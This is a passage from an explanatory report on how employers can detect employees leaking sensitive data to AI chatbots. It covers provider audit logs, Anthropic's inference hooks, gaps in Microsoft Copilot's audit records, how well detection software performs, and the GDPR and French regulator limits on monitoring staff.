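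Anthropic's Activity Feed and the transcripts from users' machines exist only from the day the customer switches them on. Claude stores ordinary chats anyway, and the security vendor Forcepoint advertises that it loads past activity as soon as a customer connects. In a training course, Anthropic tells administrators to switch on recording before employees get access, because nobody can recover the missing records later. It also accepts that a company with no one to review the records may leave the API off for the time being, even though activity from that period will be missing.

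Anthropic warns that a company downloading the logs can also permanently miss sessions if its software requests only those active since the exact time of its last check, because Anthropic may still have been processing some of them at that moment. Overlapping each request with the previous one by a few minutes avoids this.

| Record | Includes prompt text | How long the provider keeps it |
|---|---|---|
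| OpenAI compliance logs | Yes, if a workspace owner grants access | 30 days |
| Claude audit log download | No | Covers the past 180 days |
| Claude Activity Feed | No | Six years |
| Claude chats and files | Yes | Until a user deletes them or the company's retention period ends |
| Cowork and Claude Code sessions on users' machines | Yes, with text from the files the agent read | Six years, unless the company sets another period |

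### Microsoft's records of Copilot

Copilot works inside Microsoft 365, where many companies keep their email and documents, so its records can show which company files it used to answer a question. Microsoft logs Copilot use automatically if the customer has auditing turned on. According to Microsoft, an entry shows who used Copilot, when and in which service, and identifies the files it opened and any sensitivity labels on them (tags such as "Confidential").

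CIAOPS's *Copilot audit logs in Purview* (2026), a guide for administrators, explains that an audit search shows that an exchange took place and which files it involved, but not the wording. Administrators have to use another part of Purview to read the prompts and answers. Splunk's *Getting Started With Copilot Log Analysis for Security in Microsoft 365* defends keeping the text separate because an attacker who took over an administrator's account could otherwise collect company secrets from a general log.

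Purview can also record the use of AI apps from other companies, but Microsoft charges for those logs by volume of use and keeps them for 180 days. For agents that customers build with Copilot Studio, Microsoft's agent-building tool, Microsoft states in its documentation only that Purview "attempts to retrieve" the chat text for each event, so an investigator may find an event without its conversation.

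### The gaps in Microsoft's audit log

In August 2025 Zack Korman, chief technology officer of the software company Pistachio, reported in "Copilot broke your audit log" that, under certain conditions, Copilot could summarise a document stored in SharePoint, Microsoft's file-sharing service, without the log entry mentioning the document. An employee could therefore have obtained the contents of a sensitive file through Copilot without the log showing it. Office 365 for IT Pros' *Microsoft Fixes Copilot Audit Records* (2025) confirms that the gap existed and that Microsoft fixed it.

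Korman found the problem by chance in early July and reported it. Microsoft fixed it in August but told Korman that it would not notify customers, so Korman disclosed it publicly, according to Neowin's *Microsoft Copilot's quiet flaw exposes audit log failures*. heise online's *AI assistant* reports that Microsoft had known of the flaw for months, which would mean that someone told the company before Korman did. heise online also claims in the headline that Copilot falsified the logs, but this is an overstatement, since the entries were incomplete rather than false.

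The decision not to notify customers did more lasting harm than the flaw. The repair made new entries complete but did not restore the file names missing from old ones. Without notice, a company that had relied on the log in an investigation that spring had no way to know it should look again.

Another gap opened soon afterwards. Datadog Security Labs' *Uncovering agent logging gaps in Copilot Studio* (2026) reports that from at least 29 August to 25 September 2025, Copilot Studio did not log four kinds of administrative action, including changes to an agent's sharing, sign-in and logging settings. Datadog told Microsoft on 2 September, and Microsoft rated the problem important and fixed it by 5 October. Logging of two of the four kinds later became unreliable again, and remained so when Datadog published its findings in March 2026.

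Outside researchers found both problems. A missing entry is hard for the customer to notice, because the log looks the same as it would if the event had never happened.

### Inference hooks

Compliance APIs supply records after the event. Since 5 August 2026 Anthropic has also let Enterprise customers check prompts before the model answers them, through a feature called inference hooks. The feature left beta on 20 October.

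To use it, the customer runs a server, or has a security vendor run one, and registers its address with Anthropic. When the sales manager sends a prompt, Anthropic holds it and forwards the text of the whole conversation to that server. The server checks the text, for instance against the company's DLP rules, and replies "allow" or "deny". If the reply is "allow", the model answers as usual; otherwise the manager sees an explanation and the Activity Feed records the refusal.

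The company's server has five seconds to answer by default. According to Anthropic's *Inference hooks*, the company must choose whether Anthropic blocks the prompt or lets it through unchecked if the server doesn't answer in time. If the company chooses blocking, a fault in its server stops everyone there from using Claude. The company can also test its rules in a mode that records verdicts without blocking anything, apply the checks to only a share of prompts, or exempt people in certain roles.

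The hook covers the chatbot, Cowork, Claude Code and the Claude add-ins for office software, on any device. Before its launch, according to Anthropic's announcement, *Inference hooks* (2026), the only built-in check of this kind was in Claude Code, on the developer's own machine. An employer that buys the feature gets one checkpoint for both the workspace and agent cases, which is hard to get from a browser control or a network proxy.

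When a coding agent reads a source file, the contents travel to Anthropic as the result of a tool call. The company's server can refuse them before the model processes them, but by then the file has left the laptop. An optional setting also sends the server each tool call before it runs, so the server can stop the agent from opening the file. This earlier check can use only details such as the file's name and location.

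The hook can keep a prompt from the model, but the text has already reached Anthropic's servers. On claude.ai, a blocked message stays in the conversation, so the customer list would still be in the manager's chat history and the company would have to delete it separately. If a vendor runs the server, the vendor also receives a copy of every conversation it checks.

Inference hooks can only allow or deny a prompt, so they cannot remove a customer's name and let the rest through. They receive text extracted from attachments but no images, so a screenshot of a customer list would pass unchecked. Each check covers the whole conversation, so a server that blocks one message will probably block every later one until the user edits the offending message or starts a new chat. The hooks don't apply to the Claude Platform or to Claude models on Amazon's and Google's clouds.

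OpenAI's Compliance Platform has no comparable step. *OpenAI Compliance Logs*, by Speakeasy, a vendor that imports the logs, describes them as a record after the fact. When Speakeasy sees use only through these logs, it can observe and bill that use but cannot block it in real time. An employer that wants to stop a prompt to ChatGPT before the model reads it therefore needs another control, such as the browser checks or the intercepting proxy.

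### How much the employer can rely on these records

Collecting records from the provider leaves TLS intact, as browser checks do, so it avoids the faults that researchers found in interception proxies. The records also identify the account that sent each prompt, whereas a network log shows only a device and a destination. This method works even for apps that reject a proxy's certificate, because the records do not depend on the prompt's route.

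The main weakness of these records is that they contain nothing from personal accounts. Verizon found that most users on company devices reached AI services through non-corporate accounts, and a workspace log would miss all of that use. An employer can push people towards the workspace with account-restriction headers, but these usually require intercepting traffic, which brings back the risks that provider logs avoid.

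Each provider's records also cover only that provider's service. A company with workspaces at OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft has to collect three sets of records, with different retention periods and different gaps. None of them would show employees' use of AI services the company doesn't pay for.

Customers also depend on the provider to keep complete records and to disclose any gaps. Anthropic published that its records did not cover Cowork, which allowed Syracuse University to act on that information. Microsoft's customers learned of the SharePoint gap from an outsider. An employer with managed browsers can partly check the provider's records against its browser logs. If Chrome logged a flagged paste into ChatGPT that does not appear in OpenAI's records, either the records are incomplete or the employee used a personal account.

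### Keys that can read every chat

A compliance key gives a program access to the conversations of a whole workforce. Someone who steals the key can read those conversations from anywhere for as long as it works, without breaking into a laptop or decrypting traffic. An Anthropic key can also include a separate permission to delete chats, files and projects, and those deletions are immediate and permanent.

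Companies often give such keys to outside vendors. Anthropic announced 28 connections to security and compliance products in May 2026, and its *Claude now works with more security and compliance tools* (2026) has since put the number at more than 100. The products in *Get started with Claude Compliance API integrations* come from both long-established security companies and start-ups, and many of them copy chats into their own systems for analysis. Each product an employer connects adds another place from which its employees' conversations could leak.

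Cyberhaven is on both Anthropic's and OpenAI's vendor lists. The attackers who hijacked its browser extension in 2024 could reach only browsers that installed the malicious update, but an attacker who obtained a customer's compliance key would not need access to a browser. Nothing suggests that Cyberhaven has mishandled such keys.

Employers can limit the damage from a stolen key by giving each product only the access it needs. A company that wants to know who uses Claude and when can issue a key for the Activity Feed alone, and a thief would then get names, times and network addresses but no conversations. A product that scans chats for leaked customer data needs the full text, so this precaution does not protect companies that want to inspect content.

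## How much leakage each option detects

A tool detects a leak only if the prompt passes through it and it recognises the content as sensitive. The share of leaks detected is therefore the share that pass through the tool (coverage) multiplied by the share of those it flags (recall). In a hypothetical case where 60% of leaks pass through the tool and it flags 80% of them, it detects 0.6 × 0.8 = 48% of all leaks.

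In the same example, better software with 95% recall would bring the total to 57%, while extending the old software to 90% of prompts would bring it to 72%.

The calculation assumes that leaks are as common in the prompts the tool doesn't capture as in those it does. If employees did their riskiest work on private phones, the tool might capture 60% of prompts but only 40% of leaks, and it would then detect 32% of leaks. According to Paterson, AI use varies between departments, with legal staff using company tools far more than personal accounts and sales and marketing staff doing the reverse. An employer that relied on provider logs would therefore see much more of its legal staff's AI use than of its sales and marketing staff's.

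Provider logs can record every prompt in the workspace and still show very few leaks. Because the employer has approved the workspace, a prompt there is a leak only if it contains material the approval doesn't cover, such as patient records in a workspace cleared for ordinary correspondence.

Coverage is hard to measure because it depends on each company's devices, accounts and habits, and an employer can't easily count the prompts it doesn't see. Recall is easier to study because researchers can run detection software on a fixed set of texts, so most published tests measure recall and precision.

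### How software recognises sensitive content

The oldest method is to search for patterns. The employer or vendor describes the format of a type of data, such as sixteen digits with or without spaces, and the software flags anything that fits. Many sixteen-digit numbers are not payment cards, so the software also applies a checksum, an arithmetic test that genuine card numbers pass. Starting from the right, it doubles every second digit, subtracts 9 from any result above 9, and adds the results to the remaining digits. The number passes if the total is a multiple of ten. For example, the test number 4111 1111 1111 1111 gives 30 and passes.

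About one random number in ten passes too, so an order number can look like a card. Many products therefore also require a word such as "card" or "payment" nearby, a practice described by Hsu and Berlin (2026), in *Broad and Efficient PII Detection with Unified Labels*. (PII stands for personally identifiable information, the field's term for personal data.)

Pattern matching works well for card numbers, email addresses and some access keys, but it can't recognise meaning. If a sales manager asks a chatbot how to keep "our biggest customer in Leeds, who will leave unless we cut prices by a tenth", the prompt reveals a commercial secret but contains nothing that these patterns would match.

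Fingerprinting compares prompts with documents that the company has registered. Typically, the software splits each document into short overlapping passages and stores a hash of each one. It then does the same to the prompt and counts the matches. This can catch three paragraphs copied from a contract, even if they contain no numbers or telltale words. It misses a reworded summary, because different words produce different hashes, and any unregistered document, such as one the employee wrote that morning.

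A trained classifier learns from labelled examples. Some assign a topic to the whole text, as Cloudflare's prompt capture does, and others mark individual words. OpenAI's Privacy Filter, a free model that can run on a laptop, marks eight kinds of data, including names, addresses, account numbers and passwords. It uses the surrounding words, so it can often distinguish a private phone number from an invoice number. The employer can adjust it in a way that raises recall but lowers precision, or the reverse. According to *Model Card for OpenAI Privacy Filter* (de Bourcy, Ghalebikesabi and colleagues, 2026), however, the employer has to train it further to change what it counts as sensitive.

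A large language model can also check the prompt for confidential information, following written instructions. This is the method most likely to recognise confidential information summarised in ordinary words. It can also consider details together, which matters because a city, a rare disease and an employer may identify a person when none of them would alone. It is slower and costs more than the other methods. *PII-Bench* (2025), a test with 2,842 examples, found that language models detected basic personal data adequately but were poor at judging which of it the user's question required.

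Companies often combine these methods, according to *Safer Reasoning Traces* (2026). PayPal does so in the gateway that connects its more than 12,000 developers and its business applications to outside models. *Governing Enterprise AI Traffic at Scale* (Sasidharan, Manoharan and colleagues, 2026) describes a layer in the gateway that checks prompts with pattern rules and PayPal's own detection model, for the uses that require it. The layer can block a prompt, delete the sensitive part, or replace that part with a placeholder that the gateway can later convert back to the original. If the check doesn't finish, the gateway doesn't send the prompt.

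### The false-alarm problem

Most prompts are harmless, so even a small error rate produces many false alarms. Suppose employees send 100,000 prompts, of which 0.5%, or 500, are sensitive. Software with 80% recall flags 400 of them. If it also wrongly flags 2% of the 99,500 harmless prompts, it produces 1,990 false alerts. Only 400 of the 2,390 alerts are real, so precision is about 17%.

In general, precision equals *br* / (*br* + (1 − *b*)*f*), where *b* is the share of prompts that are sensitive (the base rate), *r* is recall and *f* is the false-alarm rate. With the same software, precision changes greatly with the base rate:

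| Share of prompts that are sensitive | True alerts per 100,000 prompts | False alerts | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 80 | 1,998 | 4% |
| 0.5% | 400 | 1,990 | 17% |
| 2.6% | 2,080 | 1,948 | 52% |
| 8.5% | 6,800 | 1,830 | 79% |

A vendor that tests its product on a sample in which half the prompts are sensitive can therefore report high precision that no customer will get. When 0.5% of prompts are sensitive, perfect recall would raise precision only from 17% to 20%, whereas cutting the false-alarm rate from 2% to 0.1% would raise it to 80%.

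If an analyst needs five minutes per alert, the 2,390 alerts take about 200 hours. If the software blocks prompts instead of logging them, it interrupts legitimate work 1,990 times. The employer can make the software less sensitive, but then it misses more leaks.

Hsu and Berlin, who work at the network equipment maker Cisco, limited false alarms when they compared four detectors. They ran each one on 100,000 real conversations from WildChat, a public collection of ChatGPT conversations whose users had agreed to share them. They set each detector to wrongly flag no more than 0.1% of those conversations for each type of data. This limit is strict, but it applies separately to each type, so a detector that looks for twelve types could still wrongly flag up to 1.2% of conversations.

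### Tests on personal data

Detectors do best on artificial text. De Bourcy and colleagues tested Privacy Filter on a large set of computer-generated texts in six languages and measured 98% recall and 94% precision. They also tested it on simple English examples, with and without a sentence introducing the data, such as "This is my home landline number". The model found 86% of the personal data and secrets with the introduction and 58% without it. Recall for phone numbers fell from 92% to 32%, but recall for email addresses stayed at 96% because they are recognisable by their form.

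A customer list that the sales manager pastes without its column headings is closer to the second case. The software might miss most of the phone numbers, but it would probably still raise an alert if the list has an email column.

Privacy Filter did less well in an outside test. Uppala (2026), in *OpenAI Privacy Filter*, ran it on 32 test sets in 14 languages. On artificial medical questions it found 82% of the personal data, but only 32% of the passages it marked were correct. On financial documents it found only 49% of the personal data, but 64% of the passages it marked were correct. Presidio, a widely used open-source detector originally developed by Microsoft that relies partly on pattern matching, scored lower than Privacy Filter on every personal-data set where Uppala compared them.

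Two features of Uppala's test make the software look worse than an employer might find it. A marked passage counted as correct only if it began and ended at exactly the right character, so marking half an address was an error, though it would be enough to trigger a useful alert. The medical set labels only information about the person asking, so the model lost precision whenever it marked someone else's name. An employer would want to know about both people.

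De Bourcy and colleagues trained the model on a tenth of that set's training examples, which raised precision from 41% to 96% and recall from 80% to 96% (they scored word fragments rather than whole passages). An employer could adapt a detector the same way, but it would need labelled examples from its own prompts, which are probably more varied than a set written to one plan.

A detector's score can depend as much on the labels as on the detector. One of the artificial datasets that Hsu and Berlin used labels "Don't forget to bring your YV9022888!" as containing a passport number, though the sentence doesn't mention a passport. They had a language model relabel the data under a rule that the context must show what a number is. With the same output, their own detector found 92% of social security numbers under the new labels and 24% under the old ones. Two other language models reviewed a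 sample of the disputed cases and agreed with the new labels about 70% of the time, so the new labels are probably better, though still open to dispute.

Their results also show how much a detector can depend on its training data. NVIDIA trained a detector on one part of a dataset it had produced. The detector found 99.7% of card numbers in the test portion of that dataset, but 69% in the other test set.

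Detectors show further weaknesses on test sets with unusual content. *Utility-Preserving De-Identification for Math Tutoring* (2026) ran Presidio on maths tutoring dialogues. Its recall was as high as 78%, but its precision was only 23% to 25%, because it mistook mathematical notation for identifiers. Prompts that contain spreadsheets or server logs may well cause the same problem. *REDACT* (2026) tested rule-based detectors on an artificial test set in several languages, with numbers that satisfy real checksums. The detectors were weak on the categories the paper ranks as most sensitive.

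### Tests on real conversations

Few studies test detectors on real chatbot conversations. *Chatbot Confessions* (Mollaeefar, Van Landuyt and colleagues, 2026) is the most thorough. It used about 100,000 ChatGPT, Copilot and Gemini conversations that users had shared through public links. Pattern rules first found and masked structured data such as email addresses, then a language model judged the rest and flagged 8% of the conversations as a privacy risk.

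To check the language model, three privacy experts read 200 of the conversations. By majority vote, they found a privacy problem in 100 and none in the other 100. The model found 69 of the 100 problems and wrongly flagged 14 of the clean conversations, which gives 69% recall and 83% precision. It often missed details of people's jobs and employers, and it flagged city names too readily.

The 83% would not hold in ordinary use, where far fewer than half of conversations contain a problem, and the sample doesn't allow a good estimate of the figure there. The clean conversations that the experts read were probably harder to judge than most, because if the model had wrongly flagged 14% of all clean conversations, it would have flagged well over 8% of the total.

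The experts sometimes disagreed too. Two of them settled 21 disagreements between themselves, and the third then disagreed with them on 30 of the 200 conversations. A detector can't score much better than the people who define the right answers, and people will probably disagree at least as much about what is confidential to a company as about what is private.

In conversations long enough for the researchers to split into several parts, 60% of the disclosures came in the last quarter of the user's messages. Checking only the opening prompt would miss most of them.

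### Tests on passwords and access keys

The difference between artificial and real text is clearest with access keys. In *WildCode Revisited*, Khanmohammadi, Roy and colleagues (2025) searched for keys in the 82,843 WildChat conversations that contained code. Their patterns matched 1,380 conversations, but many matches were placeholders that ChatGPT had written for the user to replace with a real key. The team therefore trained a classifier on 100,000 artificial examples to separate real keys from placeholders.

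The classifier was 99.7% accurate on artificial examples held back for testing. Of the 1,380 real conversations, it kept 209, and a manual check found genuine keys in 111 of them (53%). In 84 conversations the user had supplied the key, but some users repeated theirs, so these conversations contained only 34 different keys. The team didn't report how many keys the patterns or the classifier missed, so recall is unknown.

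Those 84 conversations are about 0.1% of the total. Because they are so rare, software with a 2% false-alarm rate would produce about 25 false alerts for each true one. Pattern matching alone does little better in source code. *Secret Breach Detection in Source Code with Large Language Models* (2025) uses a collection in which 761 patterns matched 97,479 strings in 818 public code repositories, and only 15,084 of those strings, about 15%, were real secrets.

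De Bourcy and colleagues obtained better results with Privacy Filter on code files, with 97% recall and 75% precision. About a quarter of the word fragments that the model marked as secret were therefore not part of a real credential. They counted as secrets only the strings that the test set labels as real credentials, not those it labels as false or uncertain.

The table brings together the main results. They are not directly comparable, because the studies counted errors in different ways.

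| Test | Type of text | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Privacy Filter, personal data, OpenAI's own test | Artificial | 98% | 94% |
| Privacy Filter, medical questions, outside test | Artificial | 82% | 32% |
| Privacy Filter, financial documents, outside test | Artificial | 49% | 64% |
| Presidio, maths tutoring | Tutoring dialogues | Up to 78% | 23–25% |
| Language model as judge, privacy problems | Real shared chats | 69% | 83%, in a sample that was half positive |
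| Privacy Filter, passwords and keys | Code files | 97% | 75% |
| Patterns and a classifier, access keys | Real coding chats | Not known | 53% |

None of these tests covers fingerprinting or confidential business text, such as a strategy memo or a draft contract. The results also apply only to people who are not trying to get around the checks, since deliberate evasion would lower both coverage and recall.

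### What vendors report

Vendors have published far larger samples from real workplaces. Their figures cover what their own products flagged, and the vendors sell those products to employers worried about leaks.

The most detailed figures come from Harmonic Security, whose browser software checks prompts. Its report *What 22 Million Enterprise AI Prompts Reveal About Shadow AI in 2025* (2026) covers 22.5 million prompts and file uploads from customers in the United States and United Kingdom. The software detected 579,113 instances of sensitive data, or 2.6 per hundred prompts and uploads. The share of prompts and uploads with sensitive data could be lower, because one prompt may contain several instances.

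Code made up 26.5% of the instances Harmonic counted, legal text 22.3%, financial projections and investment data 13.3%, and material on mergers and acquisitions 12.6%. Passwords and access keys made up only 1%. The published tests measure how well software finds personal data and keys, but most of what Harmonic counts is code and business text. Software can recognise code in a prompt fairly easily, but telling the company's own code from public examples is much harder.

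The article gives no error rates, so readers can't tell how many of the reported instances were false. With a false-alarm rate of 2%, the software would have produced nearly 450,000 false instances, more than three-quarters of the number it reported, though the actual rate may be far lower.

A sensitive instance is also not necessarily a leak. Harmonic's count includes data that employees sent to tools their employer had approved, and according to the article, legal text in a specialist legal AI service could be fine. Only 98,034 of the instances (16.9%) went through free personal accounts.

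Harmonic's earlier samples gave different results:

| Published | Sample | Sensitive content |
|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | Tens of thousands of prompts | 8.5% of prompts |
| July 2025 | 1 million prompts and 20,000 files | Over 4% of prompts, nearly 22% of files |
| January 2026 | 22.5 million prompts and uploads | 2.6 instances per 100 |

The first row comes from Security Boulevard's *Almost 10% of GenAI Prompts Include Sensitive Data* (2025), and the second from SC Media's *Almost a quarter of the files workers upload to AI*. The fall from 8.5% to 2.6% does not show that employees became more careful, because the last sample covers 665 tools, including translation and design services, where Harmonic found very little sensitive data. The categories also seem to have changed, since customer and employee data made up over 70% of the sensitive material in January 2025, but neither was among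 the five largest categories for 2025 as a whole.

Estimates of the share passing through free accounts also vary. Axios' *Workers are spilling secrets to chatbots* (2025) reported from Harmonic's data that about a quarter of sensitive prompts went through free ChatGPT accounts and another 15% through free Gemini accounts. Together, these shares are more than twice the 16.9% that Harmonic later reported for free personal accounts over the whole year. Differences in customers, tools or definitions could explain the gap.

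Netskope, which sells a cloud proxy, recorded an average of 223 incidents a month per organisation in which users sent sensitive data to AI apps, and 2,100 a month in the top quarter, according to ITPro's *Generative AI data violations more than doubled last year*. These are violations of data policies, so a customer with stricter rules will record more of them. The figures don't include the total number of prompts, so they can't be used to work out what share contained sensitive data.

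How a study defines leakage can change the result more than the sample does. *Inferential Privacy Leakage in Anonymized Conversational AI Logs* (2026) used a language model to check 1.24 million messages to ChatGPT for twenty kinds of personal disclosure and flagged 34.5% of them. Mollaeefar and colleagues flagged 8% of whole conversations. The first study would count a user's mention of their own education or relationship, but few employers would call that a leak.

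An employer therefore can't use a vendor's base rate to predict how many false alarms it will get. It would have to check a sample of its employees' prompts against its own definition, so someone would have to read them.

### Comparing the options

None of these studies or vendor reports compares network metadata, interception, browser controls and provider logs on the same real leaks, and it is unclear whether any independent team has done so. A vendor's count includes only what its own product detected, and a leak that every control missed would appear in none of their records. A fair comparison would therefore need a list of leaks from another source.

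Harmonic's data allows an indirect comparison between browser software and provider logs. Its browser software recorded the 98,034 sensitive instances on free personal accounts, none of which would have appeared in the employers' provider logs. These figures cover only browser use, so they are weak evidence about coding agents.

Without measured results, we can compare the options only by what each lets the employer see. The table compares them for the sales manager and the developer, each using a managed laptop whose traffic passes through the employer's network or proxy. For a private phone with its own mobile connection, every column would be empty except provider logs in the workspace case.

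The options also differ in whether they can stop a leak or only record it. Network metadata identifies only the service, so the employer can block all use of it or none. Cisco lets customers of its Umbrella security service block ChatGPT for everyone or for chosen groups, using DNS or web rules. Its separate DLP feature can block individual prompts, including those that contain source code. The controls listed in the table as able to block prompts can do so only when the software recognises the content as sensitive, so the error rates above still apply.

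| Case | Network metadata | Interception | Browser controls | Provider logs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Customer list pasted into the company workspace | Shows the service, time and volume. Can block only the whole service | Shows the list and the account. Can block the prompt | Show the paste and the site. Can block the paste | Show the list, the account and the time. Record only, though Claude's inference hooks can keep a prompt from the model |
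| Customer list pasted into a personal account | Shows the same as for the workspace. Can block only the whole service | Shows the list and the account. Can block the prompt or, with some providers, the account | Show the paste and the site, but often not the account. Can block the paste | Show nothing and can stop nothing |
| Source files sent by a coding agent | Shows steady traffic to the provider. Can block only the provider's address | Shows the files if the agent accepts the proxy's certificate. Can block the request | Show nothing. Separate device software may record that the agent ran and which files it opened | On a company subscription, show the text the agent read. Record only, apart from inference hooks. On a private one, show nothing |

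## What privacy and employment law allows

The law may forbid an employer to read its employees' prompts even if it has the technical means. In the European Union the main limit is the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied to personal data, meaning information about identifiable people, since May 2018. The United Kingdom kept a close copy of it after leaving the EU. A log entry showing that the sales manager pasted something into ChatGPT at 2:03 is personal data about the manager. If the entry includes the pasted text, it is also personal data about the customers on the list. The United States has no general law of this kind, so employers there have to consider wiretap statutes, state privacy laws and labour law.

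Under the GDPR, an employer that monitors employees must have a legal basis, show that the monitoring is necessary and proportionate, tell employees about it, and delete the records once it no longer needs them. In some countries, employment law also gives employees' representatives a say.

### Why consent is a weak basis

Consent is valid under the GDPR only if people give it freely and can withdraw it without suffering for it. The Article 29 Working Party, the group of EU data protection regulators that the European Data Protection Board replaced in 2018, concluded in Opinion 2/2017 that employees can seldom refuse freely because they depend on their employer. For example, a sales manager who refused monitoring on a company laptop would have trouble doing the job. Leaving default settings unchanged doesn't count as consent, because consent requires an active choice.

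Britain's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), agrees. Its *Data protection and monitoring workers* accepts consent only where workers have a genuine choice, for example if they can sign in with a PIN instead of a fingerprint. Workers have no similar alternative when a proxy decrypts the whole office's traffic.

Most employers therefore rely on legitimate interests. The employer must have a legitimate purpose, the monitoring must be necessary for it, and the employees' interests and rights must not outweigh it. Preventing leakage easily counts as a legitimate purpose, so disputes tend to concern the other two conditions. Employees can object on grounds specific to their situation, and the employer must then stop unless it can show compelling reasons to continue or needs the data for a legal claim.

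Under CNIL's *Recommandation sur le déploiement d'un serveur mandataire web filtrant* (2026), the French data protection regulator's guidance on web filtering proxies, a legal obligation can justify monitoring only if the legal text imposes it explicitly. The GDPR's general duty to keep data secure does not by itself oblige anyone to install such a proxy. This largely rules out legal obligation as a basis for monitoring, which employers might prefer because employees have no right to object to processing on that basis. A bank that must by law record certain communications has a stronger case for using it than a retailer worried about leaks.

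Data about health, religion, trade union membership and some other subjects gets extra protection, and an employer that is likely to collect it needs a further legal ground. The ICO applies this rule even when the employer collects the data by accident, as a bank might when it scans all its email for fraud. An intercepting proxy that decrypts everything is the most likely to collect such data. Provider logs cover only the workspace, but they can contain it too, because employees may ask a work chatbot about an illness. A browser rule that records only that someone pasted a card number is much less likely to collect it.

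### Bărbulescu v. Romania

The leading European judgment on reading employees' messages concerns Bogdan Bărbulescu, a sales engineer at a private Romanian company. As Chatzinikolaou (2017) recounts, his employer asked him to open a Yahoo Messenger account to answer customers. The company's rules banned private use of its computers. In July 2007 the company recorded his messages for just over a week. When he insisted in writing that he had used the account only for work, the company produced a 45-page transcript that included messages to his brother and his fiancée, some about his health and sex life. It then dismissed him.

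The Romanian courts upheld the dismissal, and in 2016 a chamber of the European Court of Human Rights found no fault with their decision. On 5 September 2017 the Grand Chamber, the court's highest formation, reversed the chamber's decision by eleven votes to six, according to the court's *Monitoring of an employee's electronic communications amounted to a breach* (2017). The Grand Chamber found a violation of Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which protects private life and correspondence.

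The Grand Chamber ruled against Romania, not the company, because the Romanian courts had not fairly balanced the employee's privacy against the employer's interest in running its business. The courts had not established whether the company told Bărbulescu beforehand how far the monitoring would go, or that it might read his messages. The ban on private use did not decide the case, because an employer's rules cannot reduce private social life at work to nothing.

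The Grand Chamber listed the factors national courts should weigh. The right-hand column applies them to AI prompts, which the case did not involve.

| Factor | Applied to AI prompts |
|---|---|
| Did the employee have clear advance notice of the monitoring and its nature? | Staff need to know that the company may read prompts, not just that it bans private chatbots |
| How far did the monitoring go, and how many people saw the results? | A list of AI sites visited intrudes less than the text of every chat |
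| Did the employer have legitimate reasons? | Reading text needs weightier reasons than recording metadata |
| Would a less intrusive method have worked? | Blocking personal accounts may make reading them unnecessary |
| What were the consequences, and did the employer use the results for its stated aim? | A warning on the screen is milder than a dismissal |
| Did the employee have adequate safeguards? | The employer should not read content without having given notice |

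Employees must also be able to challenge the monitoring in court.

Notice is the easiest of these to get right, but some tools make monitoring more visible than others. When a browser control displays a warning, the manager learns of the check as it happens. Employees normally see no sign of interception or provider logs, and ChatGPT's PIN lock could even lead them to think that a chat is hidden from the employer.

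### Blocking before reading

Monitoring is necessary only if the employer cannot reasonably achieve its purpose by less intrusive means. The Working Party's June 2017 opinion applies this test to an employer that plans to install a TLS inspection appliance to find malicious traffic. The appliance can also record what employees do online. The Working Party accepts that protecting the network, staff data and customer data is a legitimate interest, but it calls monitoring every online activity disproportionate and tells the employer to look for less invasive means first.

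If some interception is strictly necessary, the employer should set up the appliance so that it doesn't permanently log what employees do. The appliance could block suspicious traffic and direct the user to a page where they can ask for a review. If the employer needs logs at all, the appliance could store them only when it detects an incident. The Working Party would exempt private webmail, online banking and health sites from interception, and suggests offering staff an unmonitored connection, such as free Wi-Fi, for private use.

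Its DLP example concerns outgoing email but fits prompts well. The employer should tell users which rules the software applies and warn them before a message leaves so that they can cancel it. Both precautions are meant to reduce the risk that a false alarm will lead someone to open a legitimate private message. This could happen often with detectors as imprecise as those in published tests.

A browser control that warns the manager before the customer list leaves the laptop follows this advice closely, but a rule that silently logs every match does not, even if it uses the same software. Provider logs give the sender no chance to cancel. The Working Party also wanted employees who use cloud office software to be able to mark some spaces as private, which the employer could open only in exceptional circumstances. Anthropic's and OpenAI's records of company workspaces don't appear to include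 this protection.

In some cases necessity rules out monitoring altogether. The Working Party says an employer that can prevent forbidden use by blocking a website should do that instead of continuously monitoring everyone's communications. Blocking is simple for a company that bans ChatGPT completely, but harder for one that has bought a ChatGPT workspace, because blocking only personal accounts usually means decrypting traffic. The employer can still argue that decrypting traffic for this purpose is less intrusive than reading prompts.

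Opinion 2/2017 interprets the directive that came before the GDPR but also considers the GDPR. It is not binding, and the Working Party wrote it years before employees could paste information into chatbots. Its examples are still close to the choices employers face now.

### CNIL's conditions for decrypting HTTPS

CNIL adopted its recommendation on 29 January 2026 and published it on 13 March, after a public consultation that drew fourteen contributions, according to the legal news site Mondaq. The recommendation is not binding. It covers proxies that employers use to filter websites and detect malicious files, including on Wi-Fi for business visitors.

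CNIL treats decryption as a privacy risk in itself, because it breaks a secure channel and exposes the text on the device that decrypts it. It advises employers to decrypt only where necessary and to keep a list of exempt sites, such as banks, health services and public authorities. It also says employers should not keep the contents of decrypted requests unless the proxy finds something malicious.

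Employers should tell employees which categories of site are exempt, that the proxy also handles their traffic when they work from home, and that the employer doesn't keep the content. The log can normally include the user's identity, the computer's IP address, the web address visited, the time, the site's category, and whether the proxy allowed or blocked the visit. CNIL warns that a full web address, which is visible only after decryption, can itself contain personal data.

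For a cloud proxy, CNIL also recommends that the employer sign a data processing contract with the vendor, check whether the vendor can reach decrypted data from outside the EU, and replace employees' names with pseudonyms in the data the vendor receives. An employer that asks a vendor to categorise an unknown site should send only the domain name.

A proxy that stores prompts clearly goes beyond these conditions, but the recommendation does not settle whether an employer may store them to prevent leaks, because it does not cover DLP tools or the analysis of outgoing traffic. In its summary of the consultation, CNIL (2026) confirmed that DLP was outside the scope and that filtering must not lead to excessive surveillance of employees. An employer that justified its proxy as protection against malware would need to show that reading prompts is compatible with that purpose, or find a separate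 legal basis for it.

### Impact assessments and how long to keep records

The GDPR requires a data protection impact assessment before any processing that is likely to put people's rights at high risk. In it, the employer describes the monitoring, explains why it is needed, and sets out the risks to employees and how it will reduce them. If a high risk remains, the employer must consult the regulator before the monitoring starts.

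CNIL advises employers to carry out an assessment for a filtering proxy if at least two of four criteria apply: sensitive data, large-scale collection, vulnerable people and systematic monitoring. Under European guidelines, employees can count as vulnerable because their employer has so much power over them. A proxy that decrypts a large workforce's traffic would therefore almost certainly meet at least two criteria, as would full prompt capture in the browser or continuous downloads from a compliance API. A rule that blocks one website and stores no names might not meet two.

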